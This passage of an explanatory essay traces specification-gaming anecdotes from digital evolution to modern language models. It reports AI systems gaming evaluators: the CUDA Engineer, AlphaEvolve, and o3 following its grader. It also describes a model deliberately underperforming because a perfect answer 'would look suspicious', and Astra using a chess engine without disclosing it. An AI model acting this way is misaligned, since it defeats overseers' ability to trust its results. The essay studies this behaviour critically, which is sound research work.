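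Still, Lehman and colleagues made the collection less for AI safety than to persuade biologists and other scientists that digital evolution is creative and surprising, and that they should not dismiss it as "only a simulation". This helps to explain why they included evolved tables, dance music and robots with unexpectedly good gaits. Alignment writers had little use for these examples and mainly retold the failures.

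### Krakovna's list

In April 2018, a month after the collection appeared, Krakovna combined examples of these failures from Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others in a public spreadsheet, with a short description of each and a link to its source. It began with 30 examples, and readers later contributed another 20 through an online form. Krakovna checked whether each one was specification gaming or merely surprising. She estimated that the project had taken her about ten hours.

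She found it useful in arguments to have many examples. People who hear about a single loophole often reply that the designer could simply close it. That reply is harder to defend after fifty examples, because each loophole looks obvious only once somebody has found it. The list is good evidence that competent designers often fail to foresee how a system will satisfy an objective. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody submits an experiment whose first objective worked. Some of the examples had also already been selected once, since Lehman and his colleagues had published only the best stories they received.

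Krakovna also used the examples to separate two problems. In reward gaming, the designer has specified the wrong reward, as in the boat race. In reward tampering, the designer has implemented the reward incorrectly or left it open to influence from within the environment. She classed the Q\*bert player that made the platforms blink as reward tampering. The distinction resembles the one between loopholes in the measure and loopholes in its implementation.

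Exploiting a bug in a game differs from taking control of the channel that delivers the reward. Krakovna knew of no real case in which an agent had done the latter, and she thought this was probably because the agents of the time had too few actions available. The GenProg program that deleted the answer files comes close, although it deleted them by chance.

Krakovna kept adding to the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*. An archived copy from April 2024 has 62 entries, of which about 25 involve evolutionary methods and 14 list Lehman and his colleagues as a source. Most of the others come from reinforcement learning, including the cyclist, the boat and several agents that exploited a learned model of human preferences.

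The short descriptions sometimes omit details a reader would need to judge a case. The entry for the evolved radio leaves out the ten runs that produced working oscillators. The entry for Ofria's organisms gives the 2001 *Nature* article as the original source, rather than his own recollection. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit also has an entry, although Lehman and his colleagues count it as a legitimate solution.

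### What the retellings left out

The spreadsheet directs readers to a 2020 post that Krakovna and her colleagues wrote for DeepMind. The post defined specification gaming and gave the examples the backing of a leading AI company. Other people passed the stories on as entertainment, including Janelle Shane, who writes a humorous blog about AI and helped to popularise them. *Specification Gaming Examples* credits her alongside Lehman and his colleagues for four entries on evolved creatures. In 2026 Branwen's page still offered the radio, the boat race and the 2018 collection as alternatives to the tanks.

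Wired's *Algorithms Acting Out* (2018) reduced each story to a sentence or two. Under the heading "Infanticide", it reports that an AI species in a survival simulation evolved to "subsist on a diet of its own children". These are Yaeger's indolent cannibals. Krakovna's entry for them at least explains that giving birth used none of the parents' energy and that the children could also become mates. Wired omits both facts, so its readers learn about a monstrous species but not about the mistake in the world's design or how a designer might prevent the behaviour.

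Another item in Wired says that algorithms exploited flaws in the rules of the video game Elite Dangerous to invent powerful new weapons. According to the entry in Krakovna's list, the apparent cause was a networking fault that let computer-controlled ships combine the properties of different weapons. The entry mentions no training, score or search for better weapons. It describes an ordinary software bug, which became a story about inventive algorithms once it appeared beside real cases of optimisation.

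## What do the stories show about today's AI systems?

The argument from these stories to modern AI has four steps:

1. A strong search finds whatever scores well.
2. Scores leave out things that their authors take for granted.
3. Strong searches therefore often return results that nobody wanted.
4. Modern AI systems come from strong searches, so their developers should expect the same.

The first step needs a qualification, because what a search finds depends on which solutions it can easily reach. In one story from Lehman and colleagues, researchers evolved robots to drive towards a light. The textbook controller makes small turns to either side, but some of the evolved robots spun towards the light in loops. The researchers found that a very large share of possible genomes make a robot spin, while few have the delicate balance that the textbook method needs. Spinning worked well and was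 not a loophole, but loopholes can also win because they are easier to find, as happened with Sims's falling creatures.

The collection gives good evidence that even experts leave requirements out of the scores they write. Christian Gagné and his colleagues evolved a lens system that was twice as good as designs previously thought to be optimal. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, and scored each candidate by a standard criterion in geology. The experimenters were delighted with the high scores until an expert looked at the winning layouts, which were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. Nobody had ruled out such results, because a person trained in optics or geology would never have proposed them.

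### How often do searches go wrong?

The stories are weaker evidence that unwanted results happen often. Lehman and colleagues call their collection "greatest hits", and like Krakovna's list, it leaves out the experiments whose first objective worked. They think digital evolution probably surprises people most often because they selected for something other than what they intended. The proportion of experiments that go wrong could still be small, though it could also be large, since researchers rarely published the loopholes they fixed.

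Whether a result is surprising also depends on the observer. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers to allow for hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning about it. A reader who has just learned why a tall creature scores well may think that Sims should have predicted it. Lehman and colleagues also argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That is reasonable, but some contributors were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, so hindsight may have shaped their accounts too.

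They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. The answers would still be self-reports, and they note that checking these against physiological signals recorded during work would probably be expensive. The argument depends on how often a first attempt at an objective produces an unwanted result, and even a good survey would not quite measure that. It would count welcome surprises, such as the robot that walked on its elbows, and miss any loophole that an experienced researcher had expected.

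*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, makes a related criticism of research on AI scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals that conflict with its developers' own. The paper compares this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on anecdotes and read human traits into the animals. People who retell the loophole stories can easily make both mistakes. To estimate the risk from a particular AI system, researchers need experiments that include comparison groups and count how often the behavior occurs.

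### What happens when nobody looks?

Critics can also point out that researchers closed the loopholes once they saw them. Lehman and colleagues say that better scoring or a ban on certain behaviour eventually produced working repairs in their GenProg cases. But Ofria's organisms in Avida got past two versions of his test, and Krcah's second way of scoring jumps failed like his first.

William Punch and his collaborators used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find something like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. Physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The evolved solution put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the model scored as a very low energy. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next run broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

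The only sign of trouble in the scores was that they were suspiciously good. The physicists noticed the problem because they knew that atoms cannot share a point, and Krcah noticed because he watched his creatures move. Such a flaw can therefore be repaired only if someone who can recognise a bad result looks at it before anyone relies on it. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to view their simulated solutions regularly and to search their own designs for weaknesses, as an adversary would.

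In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster programs for graphics chips. Outside users found that some of the reported gains were false. The company then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the check for correct output. Users could discover the false gains by running the programs themselves, but they would have had more trouble with a result that takes months or rare expertise to check.

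### Does evolution resemble the training of language models?

Another objection to applying the stories to modern AI is that language models learn differently from how digital organisms evolve. Developers train the models by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each of the network's parameters instead of trying random changes. In reinforcement learning, the model typically writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the adjustment makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

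In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued against drawing lessons about AI from human evolution. Evolution selected genomes, which set up a brain that then did its own learning, whereas gradient descent acts directly on what a network has learned. This is a serious objection to arguments based on the gap between human desires and reproductive success. It is weaker against most of the loophole stories, because Sims and Krcah scored behaviour directly, and the genomes they evolved specified the controllers that produced it.

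There is also a mathematical link between the two processes. Biologists describe selection with the replicator equation,

dx/dt = x(f − f̄),

where x is the share of a population that belongs to some type, f is that type's fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. Types that do better than average grow. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a 1997 theorem by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, who proved that a simple rule for learning from rewards follows this equation as its steps become very small. For a learner, x is the probability of choosing an action.

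A second equation from biology describes how training can spread a trait that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation applies to language models. For a trait that one can read off the answer itself, it says

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s),

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user. If an update makes these answers 1.2 times as likely and all the others 0.95 times as likely, flattery rises to 24%. The grader need not care about flattery, as long as flattering answers tend to score well for some other reason.

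Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint about the answer, but the model's reward depended only on whether its answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model later followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is correct twice as often as a random guess, so a model that is poor at arithmetic earns more reward by following it. The equation closely tracked the change.

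Evolution and gradient training still differ. The Price equation accounts for changes in probability whatever their cause, and it doesn't predict which behaviours a model will try in the first place. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar equation to forecast how reinforcement learning will change a model's behaviour. The forecast depends on how common a behaviour is beforehand and how much better it scores than the alternatives. Under both equations, a loophole can't spread if the model never tries it.

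The source of variation is probably the more important difference. Tierra's mutations were random, but a language model's answers come from a network trained on vast amounts of human writing, so those answers may include tricks that depend on knowledge of how software tests work. The model also has far more information than a Tierran program about what people usually mean by a request.

Another part of the objection is that "cheating" is a human description of a blind process, which is correct for evolved creatures. Alex Turner made a similar point about reinforcement learning in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, and that it does not follow that the trained system wants reward. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a level learned to run right, whether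 or not the coin was there.

The argument from the stories holds whether or not the system wants anything, because a creature that falls over instead of walking is useless either way. But what a system has learned affects how it behaves when circumstances change. The coin agent will keep running to the right. A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards will behave differently whenever its input suggests that the grader has changed, and researchers can test for this change in behavior.

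### Evolution with a language model inside

Some current systems combine the two methods. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to look for mathematical objects such as dense packings and large sets without a forbidden pattern. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluator written by the user runs and scores the new versions, and the best become parents for later versions. The evaluator is a fitness function, as in earlier evolutionary systems, but the language model makes informed changes to the code instead of random mutations.

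Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known result in 23 of them and matched it in 36. The team also reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause was an evaluator that checked only certain points when a condition, such as a function never being negative, had to hold everywhere. The function cos(2πx), for instance, would pass a check at whole numbers, where it equals 1, but it falls to −1 halfway between them.

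The mathematicians tried to close such gaps in advance. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to arrange identical, infinitely long cylinders so that every pair touched. It might have exploited rounding errors by making nearly parallel cylinders meet very far away, so the team required every contact to be within a cube 100 units wide. In another problem, they gave the worst possible score to any arrangement in which two points nearly coincided or three lay almost on a line.

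They also found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did better with a score that rewarded near misses. For the cylinders, they scored how far each pair was from touching instead of counting the pairs that touched. This gives the search something to improve at every stage, much as Layzell's reward for noise did. It also means an excellent score is not quite a solution. For seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reduced the error to about 10⁻²³, and a mathematician would still have to prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

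These results are better evidence about current AI than Sims's creatures are, because a modern language model wrote the variations and specialists wrote the evaluators. They show that informed mutations do not prevent loopholes. But Georgiev and colleagues do not say in their conclusions how many problems AlphaEvolve exploited a loophole in, so the rate is unknown here too.

### Models that can represent the grader

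Language models also learn to exploit loopholes when developers train them with reinforcement learning. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers built four games with hidden weaknesses, including a reward the model could tamper with and a task in which it assessed itself. The models often learned to exploit these weaknesses without being told to.

A high score in such a game isn't enough to tell whether the model has learned a trick that works only there or something about graders in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They mainly studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, using versions saved at different stages of a training run that included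 no safety training.

The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The grader and the leadership had to disagree because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that everyone else likes it too. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

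A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences more.

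The late version of o3 changed its behaviour after training on documents that described the grader, without being rewarded for the change. Evolved organisms have no comparable ability. When Ofria changed his test, selection had to find new organisms that could pass it.

Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos that looks much like playing dead. A model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Ofria's organisms played dead only in a figurative sense, but the model wrote down a reason that mentioned being checked. Such awareness can make tests less reliable, and OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results.

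The o3 result may not hold for all language models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 versions also lacked safety training, so the percentages do not describe the model that OpenAI released.

Varied training may partly explain why some models become reward-seekers. If a model trains on a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works in only one of them earns a reward in a hundredth of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of it. *Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model of this idea, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij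 and colleagues, develops a fuller framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. This could help explain why o3 and Olmo differ, but comparing two models from different developers is not enough to confirm it.

### Stating the intention more clearly

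Language models also differ from evolved creatures in that a developer can tell them what the score leaves out. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a chess test by Dean Valentine on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra was told that the test measured its ability to play chess against a strong program, and that only a win would score. A chess engine was available on the same machine. Astra used it in all 20 games, won 19, drew one and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

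Hoang thought that "your ability" might reasonably include using tools, especially for a model trained to use them. When Hoang added a definition limiting the phrase to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra did not use the engine in any of its five games and lost them all. Hoang then tried 41 wordings three times each and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" was enough to reduce engine use to one game in ten. When Hoang instead defined the phrase as "your own knowledge", Astra used the engine in three games out of ten.

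The test is small, but it makes it less likely that Astra was determined to win by any means in the first 20 games. A model like that would have kept using the engine, since the scoring had not changed, but Astra gave up almost certain wins when the instructions were clearer. Sims could not give his creatures clearer instructions, so he had to change the simulation to stop them falling over.

Replying to Hoang, Brendan Long argued that a system which needs such exact wording is dangerous. Hoang could try many phrasings and see which one worked, but someone using an AI for practical work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. The objection is strong for loopholes that nobody has noticed, whereas Hoang knew which behaviour to prevent and could check the record of each game for it.
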